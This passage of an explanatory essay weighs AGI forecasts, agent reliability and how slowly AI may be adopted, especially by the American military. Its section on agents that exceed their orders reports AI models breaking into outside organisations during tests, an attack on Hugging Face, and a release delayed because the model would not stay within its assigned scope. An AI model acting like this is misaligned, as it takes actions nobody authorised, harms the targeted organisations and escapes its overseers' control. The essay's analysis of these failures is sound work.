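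Some forecasters now expect AGI sooner because of that report. The AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano were among those who published new predictions, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Their predictions don't require current agents to be reliable. OpenAI admits that its agents need people to direct them, but it aims by March 2028 to have an automated researcher that needs much less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

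Unreliability could still delay AGI if the bottleneck is research that nobody can check quickly. For example, it may take months to learn that a research direction was wrong, and few companies can afford to repeat a very large training run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics that AI will soon become very good at it, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas expect diminishing returns instead. If METR's models continue to produce useless designs for tests while their coding improves, that will support Naam. If the designs become useful within a year or so, skeptics will lose one of their best reasons to expect a long wait.

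Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton study, most clearly separate how capable AI is from how quickly it will be adopted. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work and will demand more proof where mistakes are dangerous. The Princeton study similarly finds that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable if nobody did. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan defended the framework but allowed that a sudden change, such as AI improving itself, could overturn it.

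Their argument predicts that careful organisations will take a long time to trust AI with dangerous work, no matter when AGI arrives. It assumes that such organisations will wait. Cummings's figures on how long drones took to mature come from a period when the military mostly did wait, but the Pentagon now wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Slow diffusion is therefore a less safe prediction for the American military than for hospitals or banks, because it depends on officials keeping barriers that Hegseth has told them to remove.

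### Capable agents that exceed their orders

Several of the most serious AI failures of 2026 happened because agents were skilled. One was the July attack on Hugging Face. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

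An army would have good reason to keep such agents away from its weapons. A capable agent that ignores the rules of engagement may be a worse problem than an inaccurate one. More accurate answers would not necessarily help, because the agent may understand its task perfectly and still use means nobody authorised.

Unlike the invented cargo on the Chinese ship, however, these failures are some evidence that AGI is near, because agents that can break into companies are more likely to exist if it is near than if it is far off. An analyst who heard about the Hugging Face attack should therefore trust AI less with a war and think it somewhat more likely that AGI is close.

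Marcus draws a more modest conclusion in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He points out that people at OpenAI started the test that led to the attack, and he argues that a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. He accepts that AI is poorly controlled but denies that it is uncontrollable. He may be right, and better isolation would be a sensible remedy for a laboratory test. It would help much less with a strategic agent, which would need access to an army's networks and weapons to command anything.
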